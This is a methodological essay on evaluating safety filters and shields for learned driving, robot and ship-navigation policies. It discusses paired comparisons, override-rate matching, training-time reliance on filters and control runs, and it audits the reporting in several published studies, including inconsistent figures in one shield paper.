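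*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) is a good example of honestly reporting an inconclusive result. It tested a filter meant to keep a robot arm from disturbing a nearby object while a learned policy carries out a task. In simulation with moving objects, the filter lowered the share of episodes with a disturbance from 65.62% to 27.27%. Task success was 62.93% without the filter and 61.38% with it. The drop was not statistically significant, but the results also did not show equivalence within the 3-point margin set beforehand.

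The drop was 1.55 points, so a symmetric 90% interval would have had to extend less than 1.45 points on each side to show equivalence. Each arm had 3,744 episodes, but they came from only 17 scenes, so Agarwal was right to use clustered intervals.

The success rate also does not show a large change in how episodes end. The following outcomes are calculated from the published rates for stationary objects and a version of the filter that did not track movement.

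| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, object undisturbed | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task completed, object disturbed | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Task failed, object undisturbed | 1.5% | 21.9% |
| Task failed, object disturbed | 38.5% | 16.4% |

Total success barely changed, at 60.0% and 61.6%, but episodes in which the arm failed without disturbing anything became about 15 times as common. In driving, these would be episodes in which the car neither crashes nor arrives. *VLPSA* (2026), another robot-arm study, treats the loss of "unsafe success", the second row of the table, as a drawback of cautious filtering. In a car, the safety layer is mostly meant to prevent such successes, so the share of drives completed without a crash is a better main measure than completion alone.

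The layer and the policy may also share a computer, which leaves less computing time for the policy. Agarwal sped up the policy by giving it less input and fewer calculation steps, which cut each call from 343 to 177 milliseconds. In the hardest-to-track condition, this lowered task success by 4.17 points with the filter on. A team that simplifies its policy so that a safety layer can run alongside it should include any resulting loss when measuring how much the layer reduces driving performance.

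### Comparing layers of different strictness

Most safety layers have a threshold that makes them stricter or more permissive. If two layers are compared only at their default settings, one may have fewer crashes because it is stricter, not because it identifies unsafe actions more accurately. Suppose layers A and B give these crash rates at three settings each.

| Share of steps overridden | Crash rate, layer A | Crash rate, layer B |
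|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Safety layer A can appear twice as safe as layer B when A's default setting overrides 10% of steps and B's overrides 2%, even if B is safer whenever their override rates are equal. To compare them at equal rates, the evaluator adjusts their thresholds on development episodes until the override rates match, then runs both layers on new episodes.

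*ConDR* (2026), which tests filters on simulated aircraft and other vehicles, reports collision and intervention rates side by side for each filter and for a run without any filter. Every filter is tested from the same 400 starting states per seed. The results show whether a filter achieved its lower collision rate by intervening more, but they don't show the whole trade-off because each filter is tested at only one setting.

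Plotting crash rate against lost driving performance for every threshold shows the trade-off between them. The only settings worth considering are those on the Pareto front, where no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *Layered Safety* (2026) compares collision-avoidance filters this way, using the smallest safety margin and the deviation from the desired control. It then selects the best filter using a weighted sum of the two. The weights can determine which filter comes out best, so readers should see the whole curve. If the curves of two layers cross, neither layer is better overall.

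Curves can also show when extra strictness brings no benefit. Xu and colleagues tried four settings of their filter and saw no collisions with any of them. The strictest setting lowered the number of vehicles reaching their exits from 1.20 to 1.02 per second, a 15% loss with no measured gain in safety.

Matching on travel time or jerk is often more informative than matching on override rate, which ignores the size of each correction. Where possible, the report should plot crashes against travel time and against jerk.

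### An adaptive cruise control study

In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply several of these ideas to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. They ran 12 fixed controllers, 11 of them learned from data, under four combinations of vehicle weight, road slope and engine response. The car ahead either slowed down or braked roughly to a standstill, and later sped up again. Each controller ran from 25 starting states for every combination of conditions and lead-car behaviour, giving 2,400 runs per method. All the filters shared the same starting states.

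An episode counted as safe if the car never collided and always kept a gap of at least 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel. The simplest of the three filters below assumes one set of vehicle characteristics. The adaptive filter considers up to eight sets and widens its margin when its recent predictions have been poor. The robust filter applies its limits to all eight sets at every step. All three use projection and brake fully if they find no acceptable action.

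| | No filter | Simple | Adaptive | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe episodes of 2,400 | 1,001 | 1,785 | 2,262 | 2,375 |
| Collisions | 904 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps with a projected action | 0% | 8.11% | 6.63% | 8.02% |
| Steps with fallback braking | 0% | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.73% |
| 95th-percentile jerk, m/s³ | 0.88 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 3.03 |

The adaptive filter had more safe episodes than the simple one while changing fewer actions, which greater strictness alone would not normally achieve. But jerk rose by 23% and fallback braking by more than half, so passengers might not notice any improvement.

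The robust filter had even more safe episodes than the adaptive one, with less jerk and less fallback braking. The adaptive filter's remaining advantages were that it projected fewer actions and, in a separate test, took 2.4 milliseconds per step to compute instead of 3.1. With 100 milliseconds between decisions, that difference matters little unless the car's computer is much slower than the one in the test.

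The paper's main results table includes only filters, and none of them had a collision, so the table compares how well they kept the gap but doesn't show whether there were any crashes to prevent. The results without a filter appear only in the supplement. The unfiltered controllers collided in 904 runs, and every filter prevented all of those collisions without causing any. However, the simulation contained only the car and the one ahead, so hard braking could not cause a collision from behind. Because the filters tie on collisions, they are ranked only by how well they followed a gap rule that they themselves enforce.

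The supplement doesn't establish how much the filters reduce comfort. Collisions cut many unfiltered runs short, so Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing jerk between filtered and unfiltered runs. It would be fairer to compare only pairs in which both runs reached the time limit.

Zhou and colleagues also compared filters at similar override rates. In 720 new runs per filter, the adaptive filter had 622 safe episodes and a filter with a fixed margin had 595, an advantage of 3.75 percentage points (interval 2.36 to 5.28). Projection frequency differed by 0.25 percentage points and the average correction by less than 1%. In the main test, the adaptive filter's advantage over the simple filter was 19.9 points. The two tests used different filters and episodes, but the smaller figure is better evidence for the value of adapting. In another test, where development runs selected the fixed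 margin, the adaptive filter had 158 safe episodes of 180 and the fixed one had 162. The interval for the adaptive filter's advantage ran from −5.56 to +0.56 points, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that this shows neither superiority nor equivalence.

Finally, they tried to reduce jerk by adding a penalty for changing the action between steps. This test used a filter with a larger fixed margin.

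| Penalty weight | Safe episodes of 360 | Jerk, relative to no penalty | Error in following distance, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 316 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 293 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 296 | 0.30 | 2.19 |

Their selection rule required at least 10% less jerk, no collisions, a loss of no more than one point in safe episodes, and errors in speed and following distance within 5% of the original. None of the three penalties met it, so they kept the filter without one.

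## Adding comparison runs that show where the improvement comes from

Running the same policy with and without a safety layer shows whether the layer helps that policy. Developers often want to claim more, for example that training with the layer produced a safer policy, that the layer judges danger better than an ordinary emergency brake, or that the next version of the policy will benefit just as much. Each of these claims needs its own comparison runs.

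### Training and driving with or without the layer

Some policies have a safety layer from the start of training, which gives four combinations to test. The crash rates below are invented.

| | Drives without the layer | Drives with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the layer | 8% | 2% |
| Trained with the layer | 30% | 1% |

The safety layer lowers the crash rate by 6 points for the policy trained without it and by 29 points for the policy trained with it, but the second figure mostly measures how much that policy depends on the layer. Training with the layer lowers the crash rate from 2% to 1% if the layer will always be on, but raises it by 22 points if the layer will be off.

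Developers who chose not to use the layer would also train without it, and their policy would crash in only 8 of every 100 episodes. If a report gave only the bottom row, readers would wrongly conclude that the layer prevents 29 crashes per 100 episodes.

Comparisons within a row use the same weights, so the evaluator can match them as before. Comparisons between rows involve different policies, so they need several training runs of each kind. Both kinds of training should also get the same number of time steps, because crashes end episodes early and the unprotected policy therefore gets less experience per episode.

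Some studies compare only two conditions, using the safety layer in both training and driving or in neither. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained two policies on a two-lane road in CARLA, one with a supervisor that replaced risky actions during both training and driving, and one without. The unsupervised policy crashed in 129 training episodes (8.6%) and the supervised one in none. After training, only the unsupervised policy still crashed.

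The combination clearly worked in that scenario. But the supervised policy never drove without the supervisor, so we can't tell whether it had learned to drive more safely or the supervisor was still correcting it. The supervisor also had an unusual advantage, since it predicted the other cars' lane changes with the same model that controlled those cars.

### How a policy comes to rely on the layer

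In reinforcement learning, a policy learns to avoid an action because it earns less reward than the alternatives. A safety layer can remove that difference. Suppose a car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder to stay safe. A projection layer brakes at 2 m/s² whether the policy proposes holding speed, accelerating gently or accelerating hard, so all three proposals earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". While the layer is on, the policy may keep proposing hard acceleration indefinitely without losing reward.

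Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, describe a likely case of a policy relying on its shield. They trained a policy to keep a car on the road in TORCS, a racing simulator, with a shield computed in advance. The policy learned to stay on the road, but it often let the car drift very close to the right-hand edge. They believe it was using the shield "as a crutch" instead of learning the consequences of its actions. Their training method would encourage this, because it assigned each reward to the action the policy proposed, even when the shield had executed a different one. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the car's path and did not test the policy without the shield.

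Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, ran that test with simulated robots instead of cars. Three robots learned to cross an arena with four obstacles while a filter corrected their actions. When the trained policy ran without the filter, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes had a collision, so the policy had learned very little about avoiding them.

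Action aliasing is one cause. Another is that the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions during training, so the policy gets almost no data on them. Once the filter is removed, the robots soon reach states that the policy was never trained on.

Almost any filter would look very good against a baseline of 98.3%. The baseline is unfair because nobody would choose this policy for a robot that had no filter.

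Relying on the filter isn't necessarily a fault, though. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) recommends training and deploying with the same filter. It proves that training then converges to the best policy the safety constraints allow, if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robot policies, says that using the same filter in both stages is critical because the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also judges policies by their final performance with the filter on.

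These arguments hold if a vehicle's layer is always on, but real layers can fail. Running a reliant policy alone is still a useful test of what happens if the layer's software stops or misses its deadline. The report should present the result as a failure test and use a policy trained without the layer as the baseline.

A policy trained with one safety layer learns to propose actions that layer accepts, which gives that layer an advantage in comparisons with other layers. A fairer comparison of two layers uses either policies trained with neither or a separate set of policies trained with each.

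### Penalizing overrides during training

Developers can discourage reliance by making each correction cost the policy some reward. In their study of connected vehicles, Xu and colleagues subtracted this amount at every step:

3 × Δt × (|a − a₀| / v + |ω − ω₀| / δ).

Here a₀ and ω₀ are the acceleration and steering rate the policy proposed, and a and ω are those the filter executed. Δt is the step of 0.1 seconds, v is the speed limit of 13.9 m/s and δ is the largest steering angle, 0.61 radians. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the filter brakes at 3 m/s², the reward falls by about 0.09. Proposals that the filter corrects to the same action no longer earn the same reward, so training favors proposals closer to the safe action.

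Xu and colleagues took ten crash-prone policies, trained each one further on two maps, and then let them drive without the filter.

| Further training | Collisions per km without the filter |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| Without the filter | 0.59 |
| With the filter and the penalty | 0.04 |

In the control run (middle row), extra training alone removed about a third of the collisions. The filter and the penalty together account for the rest of the improvement. Xu and colleagues credit the penalty, but they report no run with the filter but not the penalty, so we can't separate the two effects.

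Another comparison used policies trained without the filter but with a reward based on its safety calculation. This lowered collisions about as much as training with the filter did, but the cars averaged 0.96 collisions per km while they were learning. So the main advantage of training with the filter was that there were no collisions during training.

When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of the retrained policies' actions, down from 13.7% before retraining. Full braking fell from 3.1 to 0.23 times per 1,000 steps. These drops reflect safer driving, because the collision rate without the filter also fell. More cars reached their exits, so the policies hadn't simply learned to stop.

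An evaluator who tested only the finished policies would conclude that the filter prevents at most 0.04 collisions per km. That is correct for the filter's effect while driving, but it leaves out how the filter helped make the policies safe during training.

A penalty doesn't always work this well. Gadipudi and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses a filter, a safety reward and an intervention penalty during training. With three robots controlled by acceleration, between 23% and 67% of episodes had a collision once the filter was off.

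### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues' own method uses distillation to teach the policy to act as the filter would. They generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, calculate the filter's action in each one, and train the policy to imitate it. The robots never have to enter these states during training. The policy also learns from the actions the robots executed instead of the ones it proposed, which avoids action aliasing.

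Policies that sensed only nearby robots and obstacles had no collisions in 1,800 episodes run without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. They trained each version with three robots and tested it without the filter, first with three robots and then with 16.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
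|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning with the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 2.0% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 7.0% |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. Adding learning from executed actions increased collisions among 16 robots but raised the share that reached their goals from 92.6% to 99.6%.

A distilled policy would be a demanding extra baseline for a driving evaluation. If the distilled policy without the safety layer drives as safely as the original policy with it, the layer may not be needed in familiar traffic. The collisions with 16 robots suggest that the layer could still be needed in traffic unlike the training scenarios.

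### Emergency brakes and random overrides

A layer may also prevent crashes simply because it makes the car brake more. Three controls test this, using the same policy and episodes as the main comparison:

- an emergency brake alone, which brakes fully when, say, the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 1.5 seconds;
- random timing, which overrides the policy as often as the layer does but at random moments;
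- random choice, which keeps the layer's safety check but picks at random among the permitted actions when it blocks one.

Suppose the runs give these results.

| Run | Crashes in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 80 |
| Random timing | 65 |
| Random choice | 35 |
| Emergency brake | 28 |
| Full layer | 20 |

The full layer prevents 60 crashes. Random braking prevents 15, perhaps because the car drives more slowly, so the layer's timing matters a great deal. Random choice prevents 45, so rejecting bad actions matters more than choosing good replacements. The emergency brake prevents 52. If a car already has such a brake, replacing it with the layer would prevent only 8 more crashes, and the evaluator should test that difference on matched pairs that compare the two directly.

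The random-timing control should match the length of each override event as well as the total number of overrides, because four seconds of continuous braking can stop a car, while four separate seconds of braking may hardly slow it down. The evaluator should also repeat the run with several random schedules, since the braking in any one schedule may happen to fall just before a crash.

### Shield and emergency brake in a car park

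In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) compared a shield with an emergency brake in simulated automated parking. The shield controlled only the throttle and brake, and used a model of how the car and nearby pedestrians might move. The test covered 20 arrangements of pedestrians, with a 20-second run for each. When both systems were on, the emergency brake had priority.

| Average | Brake only | Shield only | Both |
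|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the emergency brake active | 19% | not fitted | 8% |
| Brake pedal use, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Jerk, m/s³ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the goal, m | 13.2 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

Adding the shield more than halved the time the emergency brake was active, presumably because the shield slowed the car earlier. The shield alone gave the smoothest ride, but jerk varied widely between runs. If the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated, the 0.35 difference between the shield and the brake is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A paired analysis might give a clearer answer.

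A production car would probably keep its emergency brake, so the more useful comparison is between "brake only" and "both". Adding the shield to the brake reduced jerk only from 1.00 to 0.93, while brake pedal use rose and the car was on average a metre farther from its goal. Cano Córdoba suggests that the combination may be too cautious.

The study can't show which system prevents more collisions. Cano Córdoba left out collision counts because the scenes were designed to end in a collision unless a safety system acted, but the study included no run without a safety system to confirm this.

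Xu and colleagues' comparison, mentioned earlier, is a stricter test of what a more refined correction adds. The refined filter and a filter that always brakes fully both prevented every collision, and both used the same prediction of whether the cars could still stop safely. Policies trained with either filter had 0.04 collisions per km when they drove without one, so the refined filter was no better for training either.

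### A random choice among safe actions, tested on ships

*JAXNAVISIM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) used a random-choice control in a simulator of ships in the Singapore Strait. A learned policy steered one ship among others that followed their recorded tracks. At each decision, the control drew 64 proposals from the policy, discarded those predicted to end in a collision and picked one of the rest at random. If none passed, it picked from all 64.

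This reduced collisions by 16.3% to 21.5% across four anchorages. In one of them, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 20.1% to 15.8% when the proposal was chosen at random. Choosing by a learned estimate of each proposal's value instead gave a slightly higher collision rate there, 16.9%, but raised the share of ships that reached their destinations on time from 89.1% to 97.5%.

The full safety layer reduced collisions by 91% to 94.5%. It can also slow down, turn or head for the goal in ways the policy did not propose. This suggests that most of its benefit comes from these added actions, since all 64 of the policy's proposals may lead to the same collision. But the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added actions.

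In one set of runs from the same study, about 84% of the layer's replacements came from a rule for ships making too little progress near their goal. A random-timing control that matched the total number of replacements would therefore have made several times as many as the layer made to avoid collisions.

### Whether the result holds for a better policy

An earlier section showed that crashes caused by a safety layer matter more as the policy improves. Even a layer that causes no crashes can become less useful, because the crashes a better policy still has may be ones the layer also fails to prevent.

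Suppose a policy tends to crash in two situations. In the first, it brakes too late for a slow car ahead, but the layer nearly always corrects this. In the second, a car pulls out from behind a lorry, and the layer usually detects it too late. The developers then retrain the policy, which mostly fixes the late braking. The table shows the number of crashes in 1,000 episodes.

| | Old policy | Better policy |
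|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead, without the layer | 80 | 4 |
| Slow car ahead, averted | 78 | 4 |
| Hidden car, without the layer | 20 | 16 |
| Hidden car, averted | 5 | 4 |
| All crashes without the layer | 100 | 20 |
| All crashes with the layer | 17 | 12 |
| Risk ratio | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The layer works as well as before on each kind of crash, but its risk ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.60 with the better policy. Applying the old ratio to that policy would give about 3 expected crashes with the layer, when the correct figure is 12.

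The ship simulator shows a similar imbalance. In one anchorage, Pham and colleagues found that their layer removed 98% of collisions with anchored ships and 76% of those with moving ships, or 94.5% overall. The layer predicts the paths of moving ships by assuming constant speed and direction. If a new policy learned to avoid every anchored ship and the layer still removed 76% of the other collisions, the risk ratio would rise from 0.055 to 0.24.

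Reporting results for each kind of crash makes such changes easier to predict, but within each kind, the better policy may avoid the easy cases and leave the hard ones, where the layer also does worse. This is especially likely if the policy and the layer depend on the same cameras, because neither can detect an object that the cameras miss.

Before the new policy is ready for its own matched runs, developers can test the layer on several saved versions of the current policy, from early in training to the end. If the risk ratio rises steadily as the policy improves, they should expect the layer to prevent a smaller share of the new policy's crashes.

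## Writing the report and checking a published one

A risk ratio measured on one policy can be badly wrong for another, so an evaluation report has to state exactly which policy, safety layer and traffic it covers. Most of what readers need fits on one page.

The raw counts matter most because readers can use them to check the other figures. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), which tests a shielded policy, reports a collision rate of 0.05 in medium traffic and explains this as 2 collisions in 400 runs. But 2 in 400 is 0.005, and a rate of 0.05 would mean 20 collisions. Readers can tell that at least one figure is wrong only because the paper gives both the rate and the counts.

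### A one-page report

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing learned robot policies, recommends giving the number of runs in each condition as well as percentages, defining success explicitly, and explaining how the starting conditions relate to those in training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds model and code versions to the list. The table below, in which every entry is invented, applies this advice to a safety layer.

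| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 7, one training seed, frozen weights, always takes its top-ranked action |
| Safety layer | Version 1.2, action replacement, tuned on 60 other scenarios |
| Traffic | highway-env, four lanes, other drivers react after one second |
| Scenarios | 200 different starts, none used in training or tuning, one run per arm |
| Episode length | Up to 40 steps of one second |
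| Definition of a crash | Any contact with another vehicle, regardless of fault |
| Stopping rule | 200 pairs, chosen in advance, with no earlier look at the results |
| Exclusions | None; one pair rerun from the same start after the simulator froze |
| Harness check | Logs identical up to the first override in all 200 pairs |
| Driving without the layer | 7,690 steps, 193 km |
| Driving with the layer | 7,905 steps, 191 km |
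| Crashes without the layer | 16 of 200, or 8.0% (95% interval 4.6% to 12.7%) |
| Crashes with the layer | 5 of 200, or 2.5% (0.8% to 5.7%) |
| Paired outcomes | 13 averted, 2 caused, 3 unresolved, 182 safe both ways |
| Fall in the crash rate | 5.5 percentage points (1.8 to 9.2) |
| Risk ratio | 0.31 (0.13 to 0.73) |
| McNemar's exact test | p = 0.007 |
| Crashes per km | 0.083 without the layer, 0.026 with it |
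| Crashes with a delta-v above 15 mph | 4 without the layer, 2 with it |
| Road exits | None in either arm |
| Overrides | 316 steps (4.0%), 71 events, 52 episodes (26%) |
| Average speed, pairs safe both ways | 25.1 m/s without the layer, 24.2 m/s with it |
| Braking above 4 m/s², same pairs | 38 times without the layer, 60 with it |
| Layer's computing time | Under 12 milliseconds on 99% of steps |
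| Notes on failures | Both caused crashes were from behind, while the layer was braking. In all three unresolved ones, a car cut in less than 10 metres ahead. |

The interval for the risk ratio has to take the pairing into account. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, do this with the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. With a, c and u as the numbers of averted, caused and unresolved crashes, it is

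√[(a + c) / ((a + u)(c + u))].

Here the standard error of the log risk ratio is √(15/80), or 0.433. Dividing and multiplying the risk ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.433), which is 2.34, gives a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.73. Treating the two arms as independent would widen it to 0.12 to 0.84. Both intervals are approximate because one arm had only five crashes.

Readers can sometimes recover the paired outcomes if a paper omits them. For example, if the totals are 16 crashes without the safety layer and 5 with it, the layer could have caused anywhere from zero to five crashes. Each of these six possibilities has its own exact p-value.

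| Averted | Caused | Unresolved | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 0.003 |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 0.007 |
| 14 | 3 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.019 |
| 16 | 5 | 0 | 0.027 |

A p-value of 0.007 therefore identifies the third row. Hirji and Fagerland describe a similar calculation for the approximate version of McNemar's test. They developed it because medical researchers often analyse paired data without publishing the pairs. Of 20 self-described matched case-control studies, only nine gave a correctly calculated confidence interval.

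The notes on failures are useful when totals look alike. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, two policies each tried 20 times to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded 13 times and the second 14 times. In six of its seven failures, the first policy couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked the bar up every time, but in all six of its failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Two safety layers with five crashes each could also fail in different ways and need different repairs.

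### One conclusion that follows and two that don't

The invented results support this conclusion: "In 200 matched drives of up to 40 seconds in simulated motorway traffic, adding version 1.2 of the layer to version 7 of the policy reduced crashes from 16 to 5 (risk ratio 0.31, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.73). The layer prevented 13 crashes and caused 2. Average speed fell by about 4% in drives that had no crash with or without the layer."

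The layer acted in 52 episodes and averted 13 crashes. The policy alone would have finished 36 of those episodes safely. These results don't support the sentence "The layer intervened 71 times to prevent a crash."

The results also don't support the claim that the layer will cut the next policy's crashes by 69%. The layer caused a crash in 2 of the 184 drives that were safe without it, or 1.1% (interval 0.1% to 3.9%). If it averted and caused crashes at the same rates with a policy that crashed in only 1% of drives, it would avert about 8 crashes per 1,000 drives and cause about 11.

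*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for comparing driverless fleets with human drivers on real roads. One is to be careful about applying results for minor crashes to severe ones, because the causes may differ. In the invented example, crashes above 15 mph fell from four to two, but these are far too few crashes to show that the layer prevents severe ones.

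### Checking the budget-based shield

Tomashevskiy's May 2026 study tests the layer from the first section that gives each episode a risk budget. He runs the same learned policy with and without the layer, which is the most important part of the design to get right. He also covers four highway-env tasks in four traffic regimes, from stationary traffic to traffic with highly variable density and behaviour. An appendix gives the collision rate for every combination. Each cell below shows the rate without the layer, then the rate with it.

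| Task | Stationary | Mild variation | Average variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.1000, 0.0005 | 0.1231, 0.0084 | 0.1992, 0.0191 | 0.0254, 0.0198 |
| Highway | 0.0500, 0.0020 | 0.0930, 0.0013 | 0.0990, 0.0075 | 0.1000, 0.0095 |
| Intersection | 0.0800, 0.0015 | 0.0418, 0.0019 | 0.0438, 0.0197 | 0.0144, 0.0061 |
| Racetrack | 0.0700, 0.0020 | 0.0400, 0.0022 | 0.0483, 0.0039 | 0.1867, 0.0045 |

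The layer has the lower rate in all 16 comparisons. The mean falls 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069, and these averages agree with the individual rates.

The full text gives no episode counts, override counts or paired outcomes, and describes the number of training seeds only as "limited". Along with the paper, Tomashevskiy submitted a code repository that contains random seeds, result summaries and scripts that regenerate the tables. The paper doesn't link to it, so readers can't look there for the missing counts.

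Without a denominator, readers can't even tell how large the experiment was. If the lowest rate, 0.0005, is per episode, the evaluator needed about 2,000 episodes to see one crash. If it is per step, 50 episodes of 40 steps would have been enough.

The missing pairs matter less for the main finding. Suppose each arm had 1,000 matched episodes, with 82 crashes without the layer and 7 with it. The layer must have averted between 75 and 82 crashes, and even 75 would be strong evidence of a benefit. But it could have caused anywhere from none to all of the 7 crashes that happened with it.

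The missing override count also leaves one of the paper's theorems without a number. The theorem limits the reward that the layer can cost to

ηΔ / (1 − γ),

where η is an upper limit on the chance of an override at each step, Δ is the most reward that one override can cost, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. If Δ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 1 when η is 1% and 30 when η is 30%. The experiments don't include reward, speed or completion either, so the layer may have prevented collisions partly by slowing the car down.

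### Deviations larger than the rates

The appendix gives a standard deviation "over multiple runs" for each collision rate. In 17 of the 32 cases, the deviation is larger than the rate. For the merge task with high variation, the unshielded rate is 0.0254 ± 0.083, a range that extends below zero. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints the author checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Under that checklist, authors should avoid symmetric error bars that imply negative error rates and should state what kind of variation the bars cover.

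A standard deviation larger than the mean can be genuine, as in the earlier example with five training seeds. But if the runs' crash rates average m, their standard deviation can't be much above √(m(1 − m)), the value it reaches when every run has a rate of either 0 or 1. Two of the paper's figures are too large to be standard deviations of a crash rate. For the unshielded policy at the intersection with high variation, the mean rate is 0.0144, so the limit is about 0.12, but the paper gives 0.145. For the shielded policy at the same intersection in stationary traffic, the limit is about 0.039 and the paper gives 0.052.

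In 29 of the 32 cases, the paper's deviations for collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance are identical. Three such different measures would almost never vary by the same amount, so these deviations can't be used to judge the uncertainty of the collision rates.

### The merge task with high variation

The safety layer helped least on the merge task with high variation, where it cut the collision rate by 22%, from 0.0254 to 0.0198. In the other three merge regimes, it cut the rate by at least 90%. The collision rate with the layer hardly changed between average and high variation. The reduction was smaller because the unshielded policy's collision rate fell from 0.1992 to 0.0254, even though the traffic was supposed to become harder.

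In three regimes of the merge task, the collision rates without the safety layer have the same digits as the minimum distances. A misplaced decimal point might explain this.

| Merge task without the layer | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mild variation | 0.1231 | 12.31 |
| Average variation | 0.1992 | 19.92 |
| High variation | 0.0254 | 25.41 |

The distance is 100 times the collision rate in the first two rows and about 1,000 times in the third. If the third rate were 0.2541, collisions would rise steadily with variation and the layer would have prevented 92% of them. But the printed average for the merge task was calculated from 0.0254, so if that figure is a mistake, it was made before the averaging.

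The matching digits are a larger problem than the decimal point, because there is no reason for a collision rate to equal a distance divided by 100. Similar matches occur with the layer on. In the three racetrack regimes with variation, the proximity risks are 0.0218, 0.0392 and 0.0453, the minimum distances are 2.18, 3.92 and 4.53, and the collision rates are a tenth of the risks after rounding. A mistake in assembling the tables could have caused this, but only the original results can show which figures are correct.

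Without the merge and racetrack tasks, the average collision rate still falls by about 90%, from 0.065 to 0.006, although one of the two remaining tasks has the impossible deviations. The study gives some reason to think that the layer reduces collisions in these simulations, but 91.6% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### Smaller gaps with fewer collisions

With the layer on, the minimum distance to other vehicles or the road boundary was smaller in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Some drops were slight, such as 12.00 to 11.80 on the highway in stationary traffic, and others were very large, such as 14.83 to 3.92 on the racetrack with average variation. The drop from 12.31 to 0.124 in the merge task looks like another misplaced decimal point. If the value should be 12.4, the distance increased slightly. The summary table in the main text is labeled "average" variation, but its distances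 come from the regime with high variation.

Tomashevskiy's explanation is that the layer lets the car drive close to others while the risk is acceptable and steps in before the situation becomes unsafe. He therefore interprets smaller gaps with fewer collisions as a sign that the layer isn't overly conservative. This could explain why the gaps are smaller than under a stricter layer, but not why they are smaller than with no layer, since nothing stopped the unshielded policy from driving just as close.

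Longer episodes may explain part of the change, since they give the car more chances for a small gap. But if the collision rates are per episode, at most a fifth of the unshielded drives ended in a crash. Those crashes should also have lowered the unshielded average, because the gap in a crash is close to zero.

Another possibility is that the backup action often slows the car and lets the cars behind close in. Measuring the smallest gaps ahead and behind separately would test this. The large fall in proximity risk doesn't show whether this happens, because the layer itself minimizes that risk.

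### What a reviewer should ask for first

A reviewer can rarely get everything, so it makes sense to start with whatever limits the conclusions most.

| Order | Missing item | What readers can still conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results for the same policy without the layer | How often the protected car crashes, but not what the layer prevents |
| 2 | Crashes and episodes in each arm, with definitions | Which arm had the lower reported rate, but not whether chance could explain it |
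| 3 | Paired outcomes | The net change in crashes, but not how many the layer caused |
| 4 | Number of training seeds and the result for each | The effect on the policies tested, but not on others trained the same way |
| 5 | Speed, completion and hard braking | The change in crashes, but not its cost or whether slower driving explains it |
| 6 | Overrides by step, event and episode | The effect on crashes and performance, but not how often the layer acts |
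| 7 | Code and logs | Whatever the published figures support, provided they contain no mistakes |

Logs should be first on the list when published figures contradict one another, as they do here. Some researchers already release them. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, which describes another highway-env shield, links to the shield's code, the trained policies and the experiment traces.

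For Tomashevskiy's study, the best first request is a file with one row per episode that lists the task, traffic regime, training seed, starting state, whether the layer was on, how and when the episode ended, the number of overrides and the smallest gap. Readers could use it to count the crashes and overrides, pair the episodes if both arms used the same starting states, and find out whether the merge rate should be 0.0254 or 0.2541. A repository that only regenerates the tables from stored summaries would reproduce any mistake in those summaries.
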